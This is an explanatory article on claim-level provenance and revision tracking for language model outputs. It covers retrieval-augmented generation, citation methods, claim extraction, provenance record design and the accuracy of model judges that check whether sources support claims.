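# Claim-level provenance and revision tracking in language model outputs

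## What an auditable record of a claim contains

Claim-level provenance is information about where a single assertion in a text came from and what happened to it afterwards. Tracking it has become practical because language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write long answers with citations, and some of the software around them logs which documents a model received and how its drafts changed. A *claim* is one assertion that a reader can check on its own. It is often smaller than a sentence. For example, "net income was $0.8 billion on revenue of $4.2 billion" contains two claims.

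An auditable record covers each claim separately because a single answer can contain both correct and incorrect claims. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in systems that let a model act over many steps, describes responses in which the retrieved evidence supports one claim, the model inferred a second that goes beyond its source, and a tool's output contradicts a third. A reader cannot tell which claim is which if the answer has only one citation at the end. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a proposal tested partly on financial work, therefore gives every claim a status, linked evidence and an owner, so that a firm can later see why someone accepted, escalated or blocked a decision.

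### Two places an answer can come from

A language model learns from a large body of text and stores what it learns in numerical weights. Its *parametric memory* is whatever it can state from those weights without a document in its input. Nobody can inspect the weights to find the page a fact came from.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* adds a second origin for a claim, the retrieved text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever converted the question and the passages into vectors and picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator with 400 million weights then wrote the answer, given the question and a passage. People can inspect, correct or replace the passages, which they cannot easily do with weights. The paper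 lists provenance as one of the open problems that motivated the work.

A model with retrieval can still draw on its parametric memory, however. On a standard set of questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have used clues in the passages or its weights. In another test, the generator wrote the book title "The Sun Also Rises". One document strongly influenced the word "Sun", but no document had much more influence than the others on the words that followed. A version of the generator without retrieval completed the title when given only "The Sun". The source of a phrase can apparently shift from a document to the weights partway through.

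### Why models began to cite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, and used human judgements of which of two answers was better to guide it. The model had to collect references, partly to make its answers easier to judge. Judging an arbitrary factual claim can take expertise and independent research, but judging whether a passage supports the claim is much easier, and raters agree more often. When the model used a command to quote from the current page, the software stored the page title, domain name and extract. The model later composed its answer from the question and the stored extracts. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

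*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) formally defines a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". A claim *s* meets it, relative to a passage *P*, if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The claim has to make sense by itself, so "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until it is expanded to something like "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports that claim, although the listener has to do the subtraction. The claim also needs a time, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was once false. The standard deliberately doesn't assess whether the source is good or whether the claim is true.

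*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, March 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters that supplied a quotation with each answer. The software constrained the quotation to match the retrieved document exactly, so raters could judge a specific extract instead of a whole web page. They found the answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that asked for explanations.

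GopherCite writes its answer first and then picks a quotation to go with it, and Menick and colleagues do not guarantee that the quotation explains why the model made the claim. They concluded from questions designed around popular misconceptions that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if these don't represent the evidence fairly. They added that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead to *overreliance*, where people accept wrong answers from an AI.

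Researchers hope that citations make answers checkable, and that people who can check answers will catch more errors. This is best treated as a hypothesis. A reader's ability to check a claim depends on what the system recorded about it, and user experiments are needed to test whether readers then catch more errors.

### From a citation to a record

In an invented example, a model drafts a note on a company called Example Corp and writes, "Fourth-quarter revenue was $4.2 billion." A citation number after the sentence links to a filing. The model also lists net income of $0.8 billion and a net margin of 19% in the note.

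The small number is a *citation*, a pointer that the reader sees. A *provenance record* is stored data that links the claim to its sources, the steps that produced it, and the people or systems that carried out those steps. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) is a specification for such records by two people affiliated with a developer of the technology. It explains why neither a citation nor a retrieval log is enough. A citation may be stale, inaccessible or irrelevant to the claim beside it. A log may show that the system fetched the filing, but not whether the filing supports the figure.

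There is good reason to have the surrounding software write the record while the model runs, since a model can invent the citations in its own text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) supports this by proving, under stated assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably separate grounded answers from plausible inventions. The result applies where checking takes more resources than the supervisor has, so it does not cover a reader who follows a working link and finds the number there.

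A full history of the revenue claim answers four questions:

- What was the source, down to the version and the passage?
- Does the source support the claim?
- Did the model use the source in making the claim?
- What happened to the claim, and to the source, afterwards?

*Support* means that the source, read on its own, establishes the claim. *Use* means that the source had a causal effect on the model's making the claim. A citation can easily have one without the other. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and receives two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have already had the answer from training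 and then picked a document that agreed, which is called *post-rationalisation*. The answer and citation are identical in both cases. If the model had cited the night-life document, the citation would have failed on support, and a reader could have seen this by comparing the document with the answer.

Many researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that a source supports a claim, but some, including Wallat and colleagues, reserve the word for cases where the model used the source to produce the claim. Readers have to check which one a reported score measures. They can judge support by comparing the claim with the source, but testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing or altering the source and running the model again.

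*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports such an intervention. The system received ten documents, was asked whether two film-makers shared a nationality, and cited exactly the two documents it should have. Faizan and Alharthi then removed the documents one at a time and regenerated the answer. By their threshold, seven uncited documents influenced the output and one of the cited documents did not. These results call for some caution because, with this small model, almost any removal rewrote the answer. Influence averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the lowest of the ten scores must have been at least about 0.65. The case still illustrates why a record should list what the model received separately from what it cited.

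Answering the last of the four questions requires a *revision record*, which stores how a claim was added, changed, weakened, withdrawn or dropped between versions of a text. Sources also change. Ozturk and Aydiner describe a system that cites exactly the right passage from a document that someone later overwrites, so an auditor can no longer confirm that the passage supported the claim.

### Two older models of provenance

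*PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's general data model for provenance, has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a particular version of a filing, or a claim. An *activity* happens over time and uses or generates entities, such as the run in which the model drafted the note. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an entity or activity; here, the model and the analyst who asked for the note are both agents. Relations connect these types: the run *used* the filing and *generated* the claim, and the claim may be *derived* from the filing. A *revision* is a derivation that produces a revised version of an original, and an *invalidation* marks the moment from which an entity is no longer available for use. A set of provenance statements can itself be an entity, so the record can have its own author and date.

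In PROV, "used" means something weaker than causal use. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but one would not normally say the picture was derived from the paint. Causal use is closer to PROV's derivation, though W3C deliberately left open how to determine that a derivation took place. PROV also has no relation for support.

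Database researchers made finer distinctions. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain them using the example of a travel portal that keeps one table of agencies and another of tours. A query retrieves the names and phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours, including HarborCruz and BayTours.

*Why-provenance* lists the sets of input rows that each suffice to produce a result. HarborCruz has one set, which contains its row in the agency table and the row for its one boat tour. BayTours runs two boat tours, so it has two sets. *How-provenance* also records how the rows combine, written as a sum of products. For BayTours, this is the agency row times the first tour, plus the agency row times the second. *Where-provenance* is the cell from which a value was copied. The name "HarborCruz" comes from the agency table, but a slightly different query takes it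 from the tour table and returns exactly the same result, so even in a database, identical outputs can have different histories.

In the note on Example Corp, the $4.2 billion figure should have a where-provenance, which is a cell in the filing's income statement. The 19% margin has no where-provenance if the filing does not state it. Its why-provenance is the net income and revenue figures, and its how-provenance is dividing net income by revenue. A database can calculate all three kinds of provenance because the query specifies every operation, but a language model's run contains no such specification, so its operators have to log the steps or test for them.

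### The revenue claim, field by field

The closest existing template for a figure like this is *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how AI agents report numbers from US company filings. It records five fields for each number: the exact span of the source, what the number refers to according to the claim, what the number printed at that span actually refers to, whether the agent copied or computed it, and the first stage at which something visibly went wrong. The paper describes what a number refers to by its entity, concept, period, unit and scope, and calls this its *binding*.

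The record includes the binding because a number can appear in the source and still be wrong for the claim. When asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, one agent answered 256. That figure is in the filing, but it is the holding of a single firm in the group, which held 2,854,645 shares in total. Across the three agents in the audit, between 67.5% and 81.8% of failing claims passed the checks on digits and arithmetic but failed the check on binding. A check that only looks for "4.2" in the filing would miss the same kind of mistake in the revenue claim, such as using a number for the third quarter or for one division.

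The five fields don't record who did what. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes that every AI-drafted claim carry the model version, the prompt version, identifiers for the retrieved documents and any human edits, all expressed in PROV. The list is sensible, though the paper supports the design with worked examples and no measurements. Ozturk and Aydiner propose that when a measurement is missing, the record should mark it as missing and give the reason, and should never substitute a zero or a default score. The following record combines these elements, with invented contents.

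| Field | Content for the revenue claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Fourth-quarter revenue was $4.2 billion" |
| Standalone form | Example Corp's consolidated revenue for the three months to 31 December 2025 was 4.2 billion US dollars |
| Source | Filing of 12 February 2026; digital fingerprint of the file; position of the cell that reads "4,217" |
| Binding in the claim | Example Corp; revenue; fourth quarter of 2025; US dollars; whole company |
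| Binding in the source | The same, with the unit given as millions of dollars in the table's heading |
| Derivation | Copied, then rounded from $4,217 million |
| Support | Supported; name and version of the checker; date of the check |
| Use | Unknown; nobody reran the model without the filing |
| Production | Model version; prompt version; list of all documents in the input; no human edits |
| Owner | The analyst who approved the note |
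| Revisions | Added in draft 1; no change since; not withdrawn |

The entry for use will be "unknown" in most real records, since filling it in means running the model again. The record has no field for whether the claim is true. If Example Corp misstated its revenue, every entry above could be accurate and the claim would still be false.

Net income gets a record of the same form, pointing to a cell that reads "803". The margin's record lists the other two claims as its sources, and its derivation field holds a formula, 803 ÷ 4,217 = 19.0%. The unrounded inputs are worth keeping because a reader who has only $0.8 billion and $4.2 billion cannot confirm the 19%. Figures that round to those two allow any margin from about 17.6% to 20.5%. If the company later restates its revenue, the link between the records shows that someone has to recompute the margin, even though the number 19 appears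 nowhere in the filing.

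## Dividing an answer into claims and attaching sources

The record for Example Corp's revenue starts with a claim that already makes sense by itself. But models write paragraphs, so software first has to find the claims in them and write each one out, which researchers call *claim extraction*. Most extractors come from work on automated fact-checking, where a program divides a long answer into claims and looks for evidence on each.

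### From a sentence to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes the steps in Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research. Suppose the note on Example Corp contains this passage: "Example Corp finished 2025 impressively. In the fourth quarter, its net income was $0.8 billion on revenue of $4.2 billion, which reflects good management."

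Ordinary software splits the passage into two sentences and attaches the user's question and some neighbouring sentences to each. A language model then selects the checkable content. It drops the first sentence because it is an opinion and rewrites the second without the remark about management.

Next, the model checks for ambiguity. "Its" refers to Example Corp, and the previous sentence shows that the fourth quarter is that of 2025. An ambiguity counts as resolved if a group of readers would probably agree on the reading. If the note also discussed a subsidiary and "its" could mean either company, Claimify would discard the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This is reasonable for fact-checking, but an audit would then have no record of a sentence that is still in the note. A provenance system should therefore also store each sentence its extractor rejected, with the reason.

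The model then breaks the remaining text into claims, such as "Example Corp's revenue in the fourth quarter [of 2025] was $4.2 billion", and a matching one for net income. The brackets mark what the model inferred from context, which is less reliable than what the sentence states. This division is enough for fact-checking, but a provenance system also has to give each claim an identifier and a pointer to the words it came from, so that the source, the support check and any later edit all refer to the same claim.

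It's not obvious when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could go on to extract "California exists". *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has a more practical rule. It tells the extracting model to split a statement when its parts could receive different verdicts on support, so revenue and net income need separate claims.

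### What extractors get wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. All four extractors used GPT-4o, which also served as the *model judge*, a language model that grades text. The researchers checked 80 of its verdicts on whether a claim followed from the text, and disagreed with five.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Claims that pass the context test |
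|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify and VeriScore rarely misstate the answer, but VeriScore leaves out 44% of the checkable details. DnD captures the most, although more than a tenth of its claims don't follow from the answer.

The context test checks whether missing context would change the result of a fact-check. A model writes the fullest possible version of a claim, and the system searches for evidence on both the original and the fuller version. For example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles might yield the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". The system could find evidence that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly reject the claim. With Google as the search engine, 11.5% of Claimify's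 claims received a different verdict from their fuller versions. In another 7.9%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the original did not support the fuller version. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with "Miller has been described as an architect", which came from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Evidence about a building architect named John Miller would support the claim, so a provenance record would list it as supported and link it to a source about the wrong man.

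Splitting an answer into claims can easily drop qualifiers such as dates and exclusions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." An extractor called RefChecker turns this sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, one of which contains only France's population of 64.5 million. VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua stores a core triple with the qualifiers attached as separate fields, so a checker can mark the year as wrong while accepting the rest. The revenue claim would have "Example Corp, had revenue of, $4.2 billion" as its core and the quarter as a qualifier. This structure suits a provenance record well because the qualifiers correspond to parts of the binding.

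Liu and colleagues ran the three extractors with a 2026 model on 200 long answers. Two model judges rated 1.5% to 2% of TriQua's claims as not following from the text, compared with 3% to 4% for VeriScore and 7% to 9% for RefChecker. When Liu and colleagues inspected VeriScore's output by hand, they found that it sometimes added context that the text did not contain. This is a drawback of its thoroughness, which also helped it produce the most claims that made sense alone.

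Some extractors drop words on purpose. *EvoTrustRAG* tells its model to preserve dates, quantities and negation but to leave out hedges. "Revenue probably exceeded $4 billion" would become "Revenue exceeded $4 billion", so the record would show no change if a later draft removed "probably". Dropping "reported" would turn a claim about what a company stated into a claim about its revenue.

Extractors also divide sentences into too many or too few claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which presents a system for checking biomedical answers, reports a hand inspection of 50 sets of extracted claims. In 12 sets the extractor had split one fact into redundant claims, in 8 it had merged several facts, and in 3 it had invented a claim. Redundant claims mostly clutter the record. Merged claims are more serious because a checker may accept the whole claim after finding evidence for one part. *Distill and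 Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. One invented claim was that ACE inhibitors are preferred over another class of drug for diabetic patients, but the answer had only mentioned ACE inhibitors. The system's support check flagged such claims as unsupported, so an auditor would count an error against the answer for a claim it did not contain.

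Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) uses biographies and answers on science and geography. Two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that needed surrounding context. By contrast, *MedScore* (2025) reports that 81.3% of the claims from FActScore, an influential early extractor, were wrong on chatbot answers to medical questions, though the sample was three answers. In *Peerify* (2026), three extractors recovered between 54% and 76% of the reference claims in academic peer reviews, and scored below 0.5 out of 1 for limiting each claim to one assertion. An organisation that wants to rely on claim records should therefore measure its extractor's error rate on its own documents.

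Splitting a claim into smaller pieces can make checking less accurate. Liu and colleagues gave a model short claims together with the evidence, and the model judged them slightly more accurately when they were left whole than when they were split. An answer that is already a single short claim needs no extraction.

### Recognising the same claim twice

An identifier is useful only if it stays with its claim. *ProvenanceTrace* gives some idea of how difficult this is. Its design has three layers:

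- A data layer stores what the system fetched or generated, including documents, tool outputs and reasoning steps.
- An index finds passages that share names or keywords with the question and answer. It ranks them by a mixture of word overlap, syntax and similarity of meaning.
- A verification layer extracts claims, compares each with its original sentence, removes duplicates and records positions. It compares ordinary claims with the evidence by meaning, and checks numbers for value, unit and scale.

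The paper's extraction example uses a version of the revenue sentence used here and yields the claim "The company reported revenue of USD 4.2B in Q4 2025". The method is meant to produce self-contained claims, but this one doesn't name the company.

The developers ran 420 financial prompts twice each through a system of eight agents, and 241 questions three times each against a copy of Wikipedia. They measured how much the number of extracted claims varied between runs of the same prompt, using the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was about 0.4 for the financial prompts and between 0.8 and 1.2 for the Wikipedia questions. The financial runs averaged about 27 claims, which at 0.4 gives a standard deviation of about 11, while the Wikipedia runs averaged about four claims, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean.

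Some of this variation comes from the answers themselves, because the models wrote a new one on every run. In finance, answer length varied about as much as the number of facts. On the Wikipedia questions, length had a coefficient of only about 0.2, so differences in length can't explain most of the variation there. A cleaner test would run the extractor repeatedly on one fixed answer.

*ProvenanceTrace* also reports that at least one of the five highest-ranked passages was supporting evidence in 91.3% of finance cases and 72.7% of Wikipedia cases. The system labelled 87.4% of 23,093 finance claims and 69.6% of 3,082 Wikipedia claims as supported. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy. The developers describe the work as a vision paper, and their own company's model judged the results. They did not compare the system with other methods, calibrate the judge against human judgments or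 test the components separately. An "unsupported" label on a Wikipedia claim may mean that the search missed the right passage. In finance, the evidence includes the agents' own logs, so a claim may count as supported because it matches something another agent generated.

Two extractors will word the same claim differently even when given the same answer. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained a model to reproduce VeriScore's claims and verdicts in one pass instead of about 60 calls to models and search engines. The two systems agreed on 23.7% of claims when the wording had to match exactly and on 71.6% when a model judge allowed paraphrases. An identifier computed from a claim's exact words would therefore miss about two-thirds of the matches the judge accepted. An identifier based on the claim's position in the text would change whenever a sentence was inserted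 above the claim.

The remaining option is to let a model decide whether a claim is still the same after a revision. *Conflicted Records* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) does this in BiasGuard-D, a system in which two models argue over which parts of a text to remove and which to keep. Each claim is a structured record with an identifier, the span of text it concerns, one of five types (such as factual or rhetorical), optional links to reference passages and a confidence score. When a model revises its list of claims, it reuses an identifier if the claim keeps its meaning and otherwise creates a new one.

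Ordinary code can then compare the claims without calling another model. After a single round of argument in one test of 36 texts, Subasi and Chudziak's check found 16 verdicts that ordered both the removal and the preservation of nearly identical spans. After several rounds, it found 6. The identifiers stopped changing within the five-round limit on 79% to 100% of texts, depending on the test. This doesn't show that the models assigned them correctly, because a model could consistently give two different claims the same identifier.

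### Ways to attach a source

The most common method is for the model to cite sources as it writes. The software numbers the passages in the input, and the model adds a passage number after each statement. If the software rejects numbers outside the list, every cited passage is certain to exist and to have been in the model's input, but it may not support the statement, and the model may not have used it.

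This method doesn't rule out post-rationalisation. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual procedure formally. The model generates a statement from the documents, the question and the preceding text, and then generates the citation given that statement, so it picks a source for a claim it has already made.

Other systems add citations in a separate pass, which searches for a source that fits each statement in a finished answer. This works on any text, including text written by people or by a model that had no documents. If the pass can only insert markers that point into a fixed collection, the answer's wording stays the same and every cited source exists. However, the search may return a document that the model never saw. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that instead trace sources through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. These methods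 need access to the model's internals and a second round of processing.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order by having a model select source text before it writes the answer. The model copies relevant spans from the documents, and software discards any that don't appear there word for word. The model then groups the remaining spans into clusters, one for each planned sentence. It writes each sentence from the next cluster and the sentences already written, and that cluster becomes the sentence's citation.

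In the basic version, every sentence has a citation and every quoted span exists. The spans were also in the model's input before it wrote the sentence, which is a stronger guarantee than either of the previous two methods provides. This doesn't prove that the model used the spans, because the software highlights them inside the documents and the model can draw on the surrounding text or on its parametric memory.

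A cited span doesn't always support its sentence either. When Google's Gemini wrote the text, an automatic checker found that the cited spans supported 78.7% of sentences in long answers to questions and 79.5% in summaries. A conventional method that cites while writing scored 49.8% on the answers and 88.7% on the summaries. It cited whole documents, averaging 2,153 *tokens* (word fragments) per sentence in the answers, compared with 65 for the selected spans. For smaller models that Slobodkin and colleagues trained for the task, the checker found support for only 45% to 64% of sentences, although every sentence had a citation.

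Some programming interfaces cite a passage by returning a document identifier and the positions of the passage's first and last characters. Software can then copy the quotation directly from the document, so the model cannot misquote it. The positions are reliable only for that exact version of the document, because inserting one character shifts every later position. They may also point to the wrong text, such as the wrong cell in a table.

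### Citing while writing compared with citing afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two methods on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. *Coverage* is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. *Correctness* combines two measures of how well the response's citations match the reference list, one that penalises wrong citations and one that penalises missing ones. The table gives the results for plain retrieval, the setting in which the systems are most alike.

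| Dataset | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 34% | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 58% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 80% | 81% | 28% | 27% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 70% | 75% | 77% | 67% |

Citing after writing had higher coverage on all four datasets, and citing while writing had higher correctness on three. The trade-off was sharpest between more elaborate systems on FEVER, where one that cited while writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, and one that cited afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. Retrieval mattered more than when citations were added, raising the correctness of citing while writing on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

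Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing for high-stakes work and citing during writing only for cases that need precision, but their evidence has weaknesses. On ALCE, citing afterwards without any retrieval scored 88% for correctness, more than twice the score of any other method on that dataset. They don't explain this result, which contradicts their finding that retrieval helps everywhere. Two expert annotators also found fabricated or out-of-collection citations in 37% of responses that cited afterwards and 41% of the others, so neither method was reliable with this model. For an audit, a source attached afterwards also doesn't show whether the system used it to write the answer. A system could reasonably cite afterwards to fill gaps if it records which citations it added that way.

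### Labelling quotation and inference

All of these methods produce a bare link between a statement and a source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, train a model to label the link as well. After each sentence the model writes one or more triples, each with a document number, a sentence number and a relation:

- *Quotation* means that the answer copies the source's wording or stays very close to it.
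- *Compression* means that it condenses one or more source sentences.
- *Inference* means that it states a conclusion that follows from them.

The 19% margin in the note on Example Corp would carry the label "inference", which tells an auditor to check a calculation.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o propose labels for a set of long answers, and people then corrected the labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward both good answers and correct triples. Their model scored 51.2 out of 100 for matching the reference triples. The best of 14 other models scored 44.6, and GPT-5 scored 17.9. Across the models, quotation was the easiest relation to get right, while compression and inference were much harder.

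The comparison favours the trained model because the others had only a prompt to explain the labelling scheme. The scoring is also strict, because a triple fails if it cites a different sentence that supports the claim equally well. Most of the gain came from the labelled examples, since the model already scored 50.5 before reinforcement learning. Nearly all its output followed the required format, so correct formatting is little evidence that the labels are correct. The labels are the model's own description of what it did, and they apply to whole sentences, so a sentence with two claims still needs splitting.

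### Training a model to cite what affects its output

*SelfCite* is a training method that needs no labelled citations. Chuang and colleagues take a statement *r*, the full set of documents *C* and the cited sentences *E*, and ask how likely the model is to write *r* under different inputs. If the citation is necessary, removing *E* should make the statement less likely. If it is sufficient, *E* alone should keep the statement likely. The reward adds the two effects, and the terms for the full documents cancel:

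reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose the model would write the revenue claim with probability 0.6 given only the cited row of the filing, and 0.02 given everything except that row. The reward is ln(0.6/0.02), or about 3.4. If the model had memorized the figure in training and gave the claim a probability of 0.5 without the row, the reward would be only about 0.2, although the row supports the claim just as well. The reward therefore reflects how much the model used the row more than how well the row supports the claim.

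Chuang and colleagues applied the method to LongCite-8B, a model that already cited numbered sentences. They sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. Then they trained the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. On LongBench-Cite, this raised a combined score for citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 77.9. Recall is roughly whether statements have enough support, and precision is roughly whether each citation contributes. Sampling again after training raised the score to 79.1, close to the result for Anthropic's commercial citation interface. The training needed a safeguard against longer citations, which tend to receive higher rewards. Without it, the model cited more text and did worse than before training on the one dataset where they tested this.

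The same LongCite-8B model scored only 13% for correctness on LongBench-Cite in Saxena and colleagues' comparison, probably because they matched citations against a reference list, while Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the cited text supported the statement. Citation scores from different papers can't be compared without checking what they measure.

GPT-4o judged whether the cited sources support the claims, so the improvement doesn't directly show that the trained model cites what it used. The trained model also doesn't repeat the removal test when it answers a question. To record evidence that the model used a source, a system would have to run the test on each claim and store the result.

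## Checking whether the cited source supports the claim

Once a claim has a source attached, a person or a model has to check whether the source supports it. In the record for Example Corp's revenue, the result goes into the support field, with the name of the checker and the date. A person can check the claims in a single note, but a company that produces thousands of claims a day will probably use a model judge. Different judges and scoring rules can give very different results for the same text.

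### The entailment test

The comparison tests for *entailment*, meaning that someone who relied only on the source would conclude that the claim is true. A claim can fail because the source contradicts it or lacks the information. A filing that puts fourth-quarter revenue at $3.9 billion contradicts the claim of $4.2 billion, while a filing with only annual figures neither supports nor contradicts it. The test automates the "According to *P*, *s*" standard that Rashkin and colleagues wrote for human readers.

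*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned the test into two scores that many researchers still use or adapt. The paper's benchmark, ALCE, gives a system a question and a large collection of 100-word passages, and the system writes an answer with citations. ALCE splits the answer into sentences and treats every sentence as needing a citation. A model trained to recognise entailment then takes a passage *P* and a sentence *s* and returns φ(*P*, *s*), which is 1 if the passage entails the sentence and 0 if it doesn't.

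- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ is 1 for all its cited passages joined together.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their sentence. A citation scores 1 if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence alone and the sentence's other passages entail it without that passage.

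Suppose a longer note on Example Corp has five sentences and six citations:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example Corp's revenue of $4.2 billion exceeded Sample Inc's $3.9 billion | Both companies' filings | Yes, but only together | 2 of 2 |
| Example Corp's net income was $0.8 billion | Its filing | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It opened a factory in Ohio in May | Press release | Yes | 1 of 1 |
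| It employs about 9,000 people | Annual report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Analysts expect its revenue to grow in 2026 | News article with no forecasts | No | 0 of 1 |

The sources support four of the five sentences, so recall is 80%. Five of the six citations are necessary for that support, so precision is 83%.

If the writer had left out Sample Inc's filing, the first sentence would fail and recall would drop to 3/5. Precision would also drop to 3/5, because the citation to Example Corp's filing supports half of the sentence but doesn't count when the whole sentence fails. Adding a second filing that also states the net income would raise precision to 6/7. Gao and colleagues allow such redundant sources because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

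ALCE's precision score handles partial support badly. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims in which one citation supports the whole sentence and another supports only the second claim. ALCE marks the second citation as irrelevant, although a reader might reasonably want it. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), one set of GPT-3.5 outputs scored 39.5% for precision under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under a revised one. Testing single claims instead of sentences avoids some of this problem, which is another reason to extract claims first.

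### How well model judges agree with people

Gao and colleagues asked people to judge the same sentences and citations that their entailment model judged. They measured agreement between the people and the model with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. The model's judgments matched the human labels for 85% of sentences and 78% of citations.

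An automatic judge can agree less with people when a system uses it to choose answers. In one test, Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On one dataset, this raised average recall from 75.3% to 83.9% by the judge's scores but from 74.7% to 79.3% by human ratings, about half the gain. A company that uses a judge's scores to select answers or train a model therefore needs a different check to find out whether support has improved.

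Most newer judges are general language models with a prompt that explains the test. They do well when the source is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations as fully, partially or not supported. The judge agreed with one annotator on 91% of pairs and with the other on 89%, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%.

Long research reports are harder to check. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers and a judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a single citation did. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Without that system, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81%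 on single citations.

Other judges make the opposite mistake. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a long report covering 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of the claims using 19 kinds of error, such as wrong dates, exaggerations and swapped causes. Six models proposed the ground-truth labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled disputes.

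The judges caught most of the altered claims, from about 86% of the subtlest to nearly all of those that reversed the original meaning, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in overall accuracy on support were within the margin of error. The test used a single document that its makers built to be difficult, and two of the eight judges had also helped produce the labels, so the exact error rates may not carry over to ordinary reports.

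Two judges with similar overall accuracy can still produce very different support rates. Leung and colleagues' scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of good citations and accepted about 14% of bad ones, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% and accepted about 2%. At these error rates, a report in which 60% of the citations were good would get a support rate of 55% from the first judge and 33% from the second.

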